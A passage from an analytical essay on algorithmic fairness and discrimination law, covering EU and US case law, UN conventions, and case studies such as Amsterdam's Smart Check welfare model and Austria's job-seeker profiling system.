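The method of correction still matters. The records list 62 people in group B as unqualified, of whom 12 are in fact qualified. If the engineer gave all 62 the same bonus, it would also benefit the 50 whom managers had rated correctly. A parity constraint has the same weakness, because it does not identify whose rating was wrong. It would also push the remaining six-point difference toward zero. Weerts and colleagues therefore prefer a better target variable, new data, or a model of how the measurement error arose. A work test is likely to be easier to defend than a bonus because it can identify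 the people whom managers underrated.

The second assumption, that models are neutral, can be wrong even when the labels are accurate. A model may still make more mistakes about one group, perhaps because its training data includes few examples of that group. Heart disease, for instance, can present differently in women and men, so a model may predict it better if the patient's sex is one of its inputs. Training the model on more examples of women may also improve predictions for women without making them worse for men. In that case nobody receives less favourable treatment, and a court has little reason to apply the strict rules on quotas.

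However, such changes can have side effects. Suppose the records contain equal numbers of men and women, and 10% of the women and 2% of the men have a disease. If the engineer includes every woman's record three times, the overall rate in the training data rises from 6% to 8%. Unless the engineer adjusts for this, the model may overstate patients' risk. Adding a fixed amount to the score of everyone in one group is harder to defend than adding training data, even if it improves accuracy, because in *Test-Achats* the Court rejected insurers' similar use of sex.

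The third assumption is that a decision policy is neutral if the predictions behind it are accurate. Austria's public employment service predicted people's chances of finding work and concentrated support on those with middling prospects, giving less to those with very good or very poor ones. The service called this objective, but Sweden used similar predictions to give extra support to the people with the worst prospects, and statistics can't determine which policy is right.

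Medical clinics often overbook slots for patients who are likely to miss appointments. If one group misses more appointments on average, its members are more likely to get overbooked slots and wait longer, including those who always turn up. Weerts and colleagues cite a study that reduced this gap by minimising the wait of whichever group would wait longest, at a similar cost to the clinic. The new scheduling objective does not reserve anything for a particular group.

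### Where the argument stops

This argument is convincing where an employer can identify a fault in its own system. The employer needs evidence of the fault's size as well as its existence. If it corrects all 18 points because the true figure is hard to measure, group A's applicants can object that the last six points are a preference.

Those six points may be unjust too, for instance because group B had worse schools. But in that case the records accurately describe people's present qualifications, and correcting for the difference could count as positive action. If accused of indirect discrimination, an employer might even cite differences in education to justify unequal results. Weerts and colleagues accept that the law draws this boundary but doubt that it makes sense. They argue that the status quo is itself the product of past discrimination, so treating it as the neutral starting point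 is another fallacy.

This argument has considerable moral force, but as an interpretation of current EU law it goes further than the cases allow. The slow progress of women in Swedish universities also had historical causes, yet in *Abrahamsson* the Court still refused to let a university appoint a less qualified woman. If correcting any effect of past discrimination counted as preventing discrimination, the rules in *Kalanke* and *Abrahamsson* would almost never apply.

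### The Breeze ruling

The Dutch dating app Breeze asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights about this boundary before anyone had brought a complaint. Breeze has about 30,000 active users a month and shows each of them only a few profiles a day, so its matching algorithm strongly influences whom they meet. The algorithm used profile texts and records of whom people had liked, and had no access to photographs or data on ethnicity. Some users said they saw too little ethnic diversity, and the company suspected that the algorithm showed dark-skinned users and users of non-Dutch origin less often than others.

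In September 2023 the Institute found no direct discrimination, but it accepted that the algorithm probably disadvantaged these users indirectly. Because Breeze had offered no objective justification, the Institute said that the company was both allowed and required to change the algorithm. It did not regard this as positive action, because the change would put the affected users in a more equal position rather than a privileged one.

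The ruling supports the distinction that Weerts and colleagues draw, but it is only advisory. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that the Institute accepted Breeze's assumptions without statistical evidence and never examined whether the company could justify its algorithm. Nobody can tell how large a correction should be without measuring the disadvantage it is meant to correct.

The baseline Breeze should use is also unclear. The Institute said that users may have ethnic preferences when they choose a date. An algorithm can exaggerate those preferences by showing popular people more often than their popularity warrants. Suppose users like light-skinned people's profiles 1.25 times as often as dark-skinned people's, but the app shows them twice as often. Showing them only 1.25 times as often would remove the app's own contribution. Showing both groups equally often would also offset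 users' preferences, which looks more like positive action. The Institute did not separate these two steps, because it read Breeze's question as being about preventing a discriminatory effect.

### Ricci and the design of a test

American law is stricter about adjusting scores but leaves more room for changing a test before anyone takes it. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, 118 New Haven firefighters took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. All ten candidates eligible for the eight lieutenant vacancies were white. Of the nine eligible for the seven captain vacancies, seven were white and two were Hispanic. The city discarded the results because no Black candidate could be promoted immediately.

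The city lost by five votes to four. An unequal pass rate alone was not strong enough evidence that it would have been liable for disparate impact. The city also needed evidence that the exams were not job-related or that it had refused a less discriminatory alternative. But Justice Kennedy added that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

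For an engineer, the timing may therefore matter a lot. Comparing several models before choosing one resembles designing a test, but replacing a model after it has ranked real applicants, because too few of those at the top are Black, looks more like what New Haven did. In what seems a sound reading of *Ricci*, the legal scholar Pauline Kim has argued that the case should not stop an employer from auditing a model and improving it for future applicants, since they have not yet relied on any result.

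In 1991, Congress amended Title VII to forbid employers to adjust scores, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Courts would probably treat a hiring model's score as the result of such a test. The ban has no exception for tests that underrate a group, so an employer with biased scores would have to change the test or the training labels rather than lower one group's threshold.

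### Students for Fair Admissions

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), a group opposed to race-conscious admissions challenged Harvard and the University of North Carolina for considering race when choosing among applicants. The Supreme Court held that both admissions policies violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection and, in Harvard's case, Title VI.

Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that courts could not measure progress towards goals such as training future leaders, and that favouring some applicants disadvantaged others because places were limited. He also found that the universities relied on stereotypes about what people of a given race would contribute, and had no clear date for ending their policies. Universities could still consider an applicant's account of how race had affected her life, provided they judged her as an individual and did not use essays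 to reintroduce the old system.

A model that adds points for race would have the same problems, and a university could hardly describe the addition as an individual assessment. The ruling is less clear about employers. It did not overrule the Court's 1979 and 1987 decisions allowing limited affirmative action plans under Title VII, and it left governments some room to remedy specific, identified discrimination that broke the law. But the Court's emphasis on anticlassification makes any open use of race in a selection model risky.

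### Race in training but not in deployment

Some engineers use race during training and then remove it from the finished model. They might use it to find unreliable labels, to give more weight to records from a small group, or to measure the model's error rate for each group. Once in use, the model gives two applicants with the same recorded features the same score, whatever their race.

Kim argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that many such methods are not affirmative action and need no special justification. As Weerts and colleagues report, she sees them as removing bias from a process that would otherwise be unfair. Her position fits Justice Kennedy's remark about designing tests. A rejected applicant also cannot say that the finished model would have accepted him if his race alone had been different. But he could object that the engineer chose the weights to reduce his group's share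 of places.

Deborah Hellman argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that using race to decide which other features a model should rely on need not be disparate treatment, even after the model is deployed. Suppose unbroken employment predicts good work in group A but not in group B. A model could consider it only for group A, which would make its predictions for group B more accurate. This differs from a bonus because the adjustment depends on how well the feature predicts good work in each group. But the employer would need to know each applicant's race when the model runs, and two people with the same career could get different scores. After *Students for Fair Admissions*, and given the 1991 ban on altering test results, an employer using such a model would be taking a serious legal risk.

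Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang were less optimistic in *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020). They warned that courts committed to anticlassification could reject many fairness methods, and looked for a safer legal basis in government contracting cases. In those cases, a public body could sometimes use race if it had strong evidence of discrimination for which it was partly responsible and fitted the remedy to that evidence. In the hiring example, this approach could support correcting the employer's own 12 points of bias but not the six points caused by schools. It depends more on the evidence for a correction than on whether the engineer uses race in training or deployment.

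Kim's distinction is easier to apply, and an employer that keeps race out of the deployed model is in a better position than one that uses separate thresholds by race. Ho and Xiang's approach protects the employer better if a court looks beyond the finished model to the reasons for its design. The two are compatible, so a careful engineer would remove race before deployment and keep evidence of the bias that the training was meant to correct.

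### The Montgomery County case

A case about school admissions may show how closely American courts will examine those reasons. On 19 October 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education*, which concerns four selective middle schools in Maryland. According to ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026), the county began considering poverty at applicants' schools after a review of its admissions, and the share of Asian American pupils fell. Parents sued in 2020, arguing that the county wanted to admit more Black and Latino children in place of Asian American children.

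The county later replaced its entrance exam with a lottery. Pupils qualify for the lottery through standardised test results, but those at more affluent schools, where Asian American pupils are concentrated, need higher scores. The county calls the lottery "colorblind" because the lottery uses a school's poverty level and not a pupil's race.

The lower courts dismissed the case because Asian American pupils still made up a larger share of those admitted than of those who applied. The parents reply that this comparison would let officials who never mention race set and meet racial targets without any inquiry into their intentions. The Supreme Court will decide only whether people who challenge a neutral policy as intentionally discriminatory must show that their group's share of those admitted was smaller than its share of applicants. PRRAC (2026), a civil rights group that supports such policies,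 points out that the county could win in the lower courts even if the parents win on this question.

The case is about schools and the Constitution, so its importance for model design is an inference. The alternative hiring model, which gave less weight to unbroken employment, invited 52 people from group A and 38 from group B, where the original had invited 60 and 30. Group A made up half of the applicants and still received 58% of the interviews. If judges used the lower courts' comparison, a claim that the employer had aimed to disadvantage group A would fail at the start. It would also fail if the employer had aimed for exactly 45 interviews each, which is the kind of target the parents complain about.

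If the Supreme Court rejects that comparison, people in group A could argue instead that the employer picked the new model in order to cut their interviews from 60 to 52. The dispute would then depend on the employer's purpose, and emails about racial targets could become important evidence. The employer could answer that the alternative was equally accurate, and that Title VII gives employers a reason to look for a less discriminatory option. Its case would be much stronger if it could also show that unbroken employment had little to do with the job.

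## What does transformative equality require beyond the model?

An employer that replaces its hiring model can change how interviews are shared among groups, but the jobs stay the same. Transformative equality also concerns working hours, routes to promotion and the schools that prepared the applicants. Discrimination law rarely requires anyone to change these things, although two UN treaties do, and those address governments rather than employers.

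### What the UN conventions require

Almost every country has ratified the 1979 Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women (CEDAW), though the United States has not. Article 5 obliges governments to change social and cultural patterns of behaviour in order to eliminate practices based on stereotyped roles for men and women. This goes well beyond a ban on discrimination, because a government may have to influence people who have broken no law.

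The committee that monitors the treaty explained this duty in its General Recommendation 25 (2004), which describes three obligations. Governments must remove direct and indirect discrimination, improve women's actual position through effective policies, and address the gender relations and stereotypes that persist in laws and institutions. Under the third, transformative obligation, the committee calls for "a real transformation of opportunities, institutions and systems", so that they no longer follow patterns of life designed around men. An employer that gives less weight to unbroken employment helps women who took time off to raise children. A government following the recommendation would also ask why mothers take most of that time off, and might respond with childcare or leave reserved for fathers.

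Article 4 allows "temporary special measures", such as quotas and targeted recruitment, to speed up equality in practice. These measures do not count as discrimination, but governments must end them once they have achieved their purpose. The committee regards them as part of the strategy for equality rather than an exception to it. It also wants employers to check their ideas of merit for gender bias. The committee's approach is close to the South African one in *Van Heerden* and differs considerably from that of the Court of Justice of the EU. A preference like the one in *Abrahamsson* could therefore be acceptable under CEDAW and still breach EU law.

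The UN disability committee's General Comment 6 uses the term "inclusive equality" for a model that covers all four of Fredman's dimensions. The disability convention also requires governments to consult disabled people, through their own organisations, on policies that affect them. If a public employer planned to introduce video interviews, it would have to involve these organisations before buying the software. An individual right to an adjustment helps only later, when an applicant finds that she can't use the software.

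Neither committee's guidance is legally binding. Both can hear complaints from individuals if the state has accepted the procedure, but they cannot enforce their views. In 2012 the women's committee found that Turkey had breached Article 5 in the case of a hairdresser whose employer dismissed her and accused her of relationships with men. The Turkish court had examined her morals but not her male colleagues'. The committee could criticise that reasoning but not overturn the judgment.

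### Duties to promote equality

National legislators can give these aims more force by imposing a positive duty, which requires an organisation to promote equality before anyone complains. The Pay Transparency Directive does this by making employers review unexplained pay gaps. In Great Britain, section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 imposes a broader duty on public bodies, which must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. An earlier version, limited to race, followed a 1999 inquiry that found institutional racism in the police investigation of Stephen Lawrence's murder.

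In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal applied the duty to face recognition. South Wales Police used cameras to scan crowds and compare faces with a list of wanted people. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, believed that the cameras had scanned him while he was shopping in Cardiff and again at a protest. He had no evidence that the software worked worse for women or ethnic minorities, so a claim of indirect discrimination would probably have failed.

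Because the duty was positive, the court asked what the police had done to find out whether the software was biased. It held that they had breached the duty because they had never satisfied themselves, directly or through independent testing, that the software was free of unacceptable bias. The manufacturer had kept its training data secret for commercial reasons, which the judges thought understandable, but they held that the police could not pass their duty to a supplier. They also held that having an officer check each match before acting on it was not enough to meet the duty.

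The police then commissioned tests from the National Physical Laboratory. In 2023 it reported no statistically significant differences between groups at the settings the police intended to use, and South Wales Police resumed live scanning. The ruling therefore led to evidence that Bridges could not have gathered himself. But "due regard" governs only how a public body reaches a decision, so an authority can study a policy's unequal effects carefully and still go ahead with it. *Bridges* also did not require the police to consider whether scanning crowds would improve relations with the communities they policed, which would be a central question under a transformative standard.

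### Green's three steps

*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2022) offers a method for asking such questions about software. Green calls the usual approach "formal algorithmic fairness" because it examines a single decision and ignores what happens before and after it. His alternative, "substantive algorithmic fairness", draws on theories of substantive equality. Much of it is also transformative in the sense used here, because it addresses social hierarchies and institutions.

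An agency first diagnoses the inequality by asking whether differences between groups in its data reflect a social hierarchy, and whether its decisions make that hierarchy worse. If neither is true, ordinary fairness metrics are appropriate.

If either answer is yes, the agency looks for reforms. A relational reform reduces the inequality that exists before the decision, while a structural reform reduces what people lose when a decision goes against them. In university admissions, for example, a government could give Black pupils better schools (a relational reform) or create more ways to earn a good living without a degree (a structural one). In most arguments about affirmative action, people consider neither, because they take both the schools and the value of a degree as given.

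The agency chooses a reform first, and only then asks whether an algorithm would help with it. Green expects the answer will often be no.

His main example is pretrial detention in the United States, where judges use risk scores such as COMPAS to help decide whom to jail. Black defendants reoffend at higher rates on average. Green attributes this to past and present discrimination and says measurement bias does not explain all of it. Detention then adds to the disadvantage, because it makes a conviction more likely and a job harder to find.

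The relational reforms Green suggests include better access to education, welfare and housing, and repealing laws that criminalised minorities. As a structural reform, courts could detain fewer people and respond to high risk with practical support. Green reports that several places stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and reoffending did not rise. Such comparisons over time are fairly weak evidence about cause, but they suggest that detention on the earlier scale was not necessary for public safety.

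Algorithms have a smaller part in this plan. They could help people find housing or claim welfare, direct support to defendants who need it, or clear old criminal records automatically. Statistical analysis can also support a campaign for reform, as it did when researchers documented racial disparities in police stops.

### Does the method escape the impossibility of fairness?

Green claims that these reforms avoid the conflict between fairness metrics. A hypothetical example shows to what extent he is right. It has 1,000 Black and 1,000 white defendants, of whom 51% and 39% reoffend, the rates in ProPublica's data. A risk score identifies 60% of the future reoffenders in each group, and 65% of the people it labels high risk reoffend.

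| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 510 | 390 |
| Correctly labelled high risk | 306 | 234 |
| Wrongly labelled high risk | 165 | 126 |
| Chance of a high-risk label for someone who would not reoffend | 34% | 21% |

If better schools and housing reduced the reoffending rate among Black defendants to 39%, the two groups' base rates would be equal. Both groups would then face a 21% chance of being wrongly labelled, and the conflict would disappear. If the rate fell only to 45%, Black defendants would still face a 26% chance. Such reforms can take a generation, and judges have to decide cases in the meantime.

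A structural reform changes the consequences of the score's errors without changing any number in the table. If a high-risk label leads to jail, 165 Black defendants lose their freedom because of a mistake. If it leads to an offer of transport to court or drug treatment, the same 165 people get an offer they didn't need. The future reoffenders whom the score missed, 204 Black defendants and 156 white ones, then have the most serious complaint.

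So the mathematical result still holds, and Green's reforms either remove the condition that produces it or reduce the harm that follows from it. His point is still valuable because improving the model would not achieve the same thing. A perfectly accurate score would satisfy both sides of the COMPAS dispute, but a court that jailed everyone with a high score would still jail 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white ones.

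Courts would also still have to choose between metrics for judging errors in any cases where judges detain people. They may reasonably want to keep the power to detain defendants accused of serious violence.

### Who has the authority, and when can they stop?

Neither courts nor developers have an obvious mandate for reforms on this scale. A judge who ordered a city to build houses because of a biased risk score would be taking over decisions about taxes and spending. Partly to avoid this, the majority of the Supreme Court of Canada held in *Sharma* that the state has no general duty to remedy social inequality. A software company has even less authority, since nobody elected it and it doesn't control the schools or the criminal law.

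Green accepts that these choices are political and wants affected communities to help decide whether to use an algorithm at all. That is a good answer for a public agency, which answers to elected officials and may have a positive duty like the British one. It is less helpful to an engineer whose client has already ordered a risk score. She can explain what the score will not fix, or she can refuse to build it, an option Green wants computer science courses to teach.

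Transformative equality also lacks a clear end point. CEDAW requires governments to stop special measures once they have produced lasting results, but it gives no test for deciding when a society has eliminated stereotypes. Green's method has the same gap. An agency may return to ordinary metrics once its data and decisions no longer reflect or worsen a hierarchy, but he expects that this will seldom be true of important decisions. Without a limit, officials could justify almost any intervention, or claim progress without having to prove it.

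Legislators can deal with part of this problem by attaching a measurable target to each reform, such as the 5% pay gap in the Pay Transparency Directive. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and a company could meet it while mothers still did most of the caring. But employers know what they have to do, and a court can enforce it.

### Algorithmic reparation

Some researchers start from past wrongs instead of a future goal. In 2021, the sociologist Jenny Davis and two colleagues proposed "algorithmic reparation", under which engineers would build systems to undo the harm discrimination has done to disadvantaged groups, and abandon systems that can't serve this purpose. They argue that fair machine learning can't undo this harm because it tries to treat groups neutrally in a society that has not treated them that way.

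Wonyoung So and colleagues applied the idea to American mortgages in *Beyond Fairness* (2022). Governments and lenders long kept Black families from buying homes in many areas, so these families accumulated less wealth. A lending model that counts wealth can then reject their descendants even if it applies the same rule to everyone. The paper estimates the cost of compensating for this difference, which a lender or government could pay as a grant towards the deposit. A grant also avoids the risk of lending people more than they can repay.

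Reparation has a clearer limit than transformation because it ends once the harm has been made good, but it is less clear who owes it. Under Ho and Xiang's approach, a public body has the best case when it is correcting its own discrimination. A private lender that gave Black applicants extra points because of what other institutions did decades ago would face serious legal difficulty.

Compensation is simpler when one institution has harmed people it can identify. After the childcare benefits scandal, the Dutch government offered each wrongly accused family at least €30,000. Such payments are rare. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,060 reported incidents involving AI and algorithms. The organisation responsible made some kind of statement in 51%, but only 15% led to any remedy and 6% to compensation. Some reform followed in 28%, and in 4% an organisation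 withdrew a product or feature. The researchers used a language model to classify the incidents, and it agreed with human coders on 87% of the actions. They relied mostly on public reports, so they may have missed private settlements.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Reform can take years, and in the meantime a flawed model may treat people better than the officials it would replace. Amsterdam is one of the few public bodies to have tested this by measuring bias in both the model and the officials. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications its investigators should examine. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and by the city's figures they find nothing wrong in more than half of the applications they investigate. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors.

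The model used 15 features, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out sex, nationality and age. Engineers trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the first version's results by nationality:

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 53.0% | 34.6% |
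| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and better on the last. The city chose to equalise the second, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. But non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate would still be more likely to be flagged than their Dutch counterparts, because they make up a smaller share of their group. The figures imply that about 40% of non-Dutch applicants and 53% of Dutch ones had nothing to investigate. If the model had wrongly flagged 14% of each group, it would have flagged 35% of the non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate and 26% of the Dutch ones.

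To correct the bias, engineers gave less weight to training records of people with non-Western nationalities whose applications had justified an investigation, and more weight to records of those whose applications had not. They did the reverse for people with Western nationalities. The gap on the city's chosen measure almost vanished, but the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew. The model's bias against full-time parents, whom the engineers had not considered, also grew.

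In mid-2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The table shows who was more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage, using figures from Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, and from Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

| Stage | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch applicants | Women |
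| First model | Non-Dutch applicants, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Corrected model, before the pilot | Nearly equal | Men |
| Live pilot | Dutch applicants | Women, by 22% |

The model also flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. One reason was that more than half of its training records were cases worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of applicants. The city could have reduced the number of flags by raising the threshold. Nobody has fully explained why the bias changed direction, though chance may have contributed because there were so few applications. In November 2023 the councillor responsible stopped the pilot. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultants Deloitte.

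The correction therefore worked on the data engineers used to check it but did not last. According to *Researchworthiness*, the Dutch Algorithm Register's public entry for Smart Check, the model treated groups more equally than caseworkers did on almost all sensitive characteristics. That description was reasonable until the pilot made it untenable.

Stopping the model did not remove the discrimination. The city went back to caseworkers, who by its own analysis were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the project, objected that going back to caseworkers was also a decision, and that their process had its own biases. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, added that nobody had tried to correct those biases systematically. They are right that a biased model is not automatically worse than biased caseworkers. But to justify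 its cost, Smart Check had to be fairer or more accurate than the caseworkers, and the pilot did not show that it was either.

### What welfare recipients objected to

The city had also consulted its Participation Council, whose 15 members included benefit recipients and their advocates. After meetings that began in autumn 2021, the city dropped some planned variables, including age. The council still opposed the project, and in March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it. It argued that scoring everybody was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

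A calculation supports this argument. Suppose 30 of 1,000 applications are fraudulent, and a model flags 80% of those and 10% of the rest. It would flag 24 applications correctly and 97 wrongly, so about four out of five flags would be mistakes, even if the city spread them evenly across groups. The city could reply that it was also looking for honest errors, which are more common than fraud and can leave people in debt if nobody notices them.

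Members of the council and other advocates thought the city was working on the wrong problem. They wanted it to deal with benefits that had not kept up with the cost of living, the constant demands for documents, and officials' distrust of claimants. These objections were to the system's purpose, and no fairness metric could have resolved them. The consultation changed the model's inputs but gave recipients no power over whether the city built it. Elected councillors had little more influence, since officials informed them only in the month the pilot was due to start.

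The city also lacked the power to grant some of what recipients wanted. A spokesperson told the Pulitzer Center that national law "creates distrust and obliges municipalities to punish". But the city could have chosen a different purpose for its software. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised it informally, asked why the city did not search for people who were entitled to welfare and had never applied. If a model built for that purpose made a mistake, someone might spend a few minutes reading a letter, whereas a Smart Check error could lead to an investigator visiting her home.

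### Austria's scores for job seekers

Austria's public employment service intended to help people, but its choice of whom to help was controversial. Its system sorted job seekers into three groups by their predicted chances of finding work. Group A had at least a 66% chance of working for three months within the next seven, and group C had less than a 25% chance of working for six months within the next two years. Everyone else was in group B, which would get most of the expensive training and job subsidies. Group A would get little help, and the service would offer group C cheaper support from outside providers. Caseworkers could overrule the software.

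Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, studied the documents the service published. An illustrative version of the model deducted 0.14 from a job seeker's score for being a woman. It made a further adjustment for women with caring duties but not for men, because caring duties had little effect on men's prospects in the data. The head of the service said the model captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market.

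The deduction applies before the software converts the score into a probability, so its effect depends on a person's starting score. If a man had a 68% chance, an otherwise identical woman would have a chance of about 65%. He would be in group A, and she would be in group B, which gets more help. If the long-term model used the same deduction, a man with a 27% chance would stay in group B, while the equivalent woman, at 24%, would fall into group C and lose access to most programmes. The deduction could therefore help some women and harm others, and women who already had poor prospects would be the most likely to be harmed.

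Allhutter and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. If people in group C get less support, fewer of them will find work, and later versions of the model will predict poor prospects for people like them. Each prediction may be accurate and still help cause the outcome it predicts.

Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, reconstructed the version for young adults and applied it to 678 job seekers under 25 in Vienna. It misclassified a third of the roughly 200 people whose data they kept for testing. Only half of the people it placed in group A found work as predicted. Among those who did not find work, women were 19 percentage points more likely than men to be placed in group A, and so to be denied support they needed.

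Adjusting the model's outputs reduced this gap to 4 points, but accuracy fell from 67% to 64%, and the share of unsuccessful job seekers whom the model wrongly placed in group A rose from 7% to 11%. Men's results must have worsened for the gap to narrow this way, so the correction relied partly on levelling down.

The service planned to introduce the system nationwide, but the data protection authority objected in 2020 that it lacked a sufficient legal basis. The courts had not settled the matter by January 2025.

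### Choosing whom to help

The main objection to the Austrian plan was that it took support away from the people with the worst prospects, and equal error rates would not have answered it. The service assumed that expensive programmes would do little for these people, but this confuses someone's chance of finding work with how much a programme would improve it. If training raises one person's chance from 20% to 35% and another's from 50% to 55%, the first benefits three times as much, though she is still less likely to find a job.

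Eppel, Huemer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Profiling as a Targeting Tool*, tested the assumption with records of people unemployed between 2014 and 2017, before the service had planned to use the scores. They estimated which group each person would have been in, then compared people who had joined a programme with up to four similar people who had not, and followed them for five years. About 28% of the unemployed fell into the group with low prospects. Wage subsidies and temporary public jobs helped this group more than the middle one. The results for training were mixed, and only one type might have brought some gain if places had been moved to the middle group. A related paper, *Algorithmic Profiling*, more cautiously finds no systematic evidence that programmes work less well for people with low prospects.

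The Austrian plan was therefore probably inefficient as well as unfair. The researchers matched people on detailed work histories but could not rule out differences not captured in the records, such as motivation. Even so, they tested the assumption the whole policy depended on, and the service could have done the same before designing a model.

Using the scores to help a different group of jobseekers could also have affected the gender gap in re-employment. *Performativity and Prospective Fairness* (2023) compares two policies in a simulated labour market. The gap widened to 17 percentage points when the employment service concentrated on people with middling prospects, as Austria planned. It narrowed when the service gave priority to those at highest risk of staying unemployed, as the Flemish service does. Neither policy had much effect on how many people found work overall. Both policies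 used the same risk score, so the difference came entirely from how the service used it, although the results depend on the simulation's assumptions.

A better rule for allocating training places would not remove the causes of the lower scores. In the Austrian model, caring duties lowered only women's scores, because Austrian mothers lost job prospects and fathers mostly did not. Article 5 of CEDAW requires governments to change that pattern, but an employment service can do little about it without more childcare and employers willing to hire mothers.
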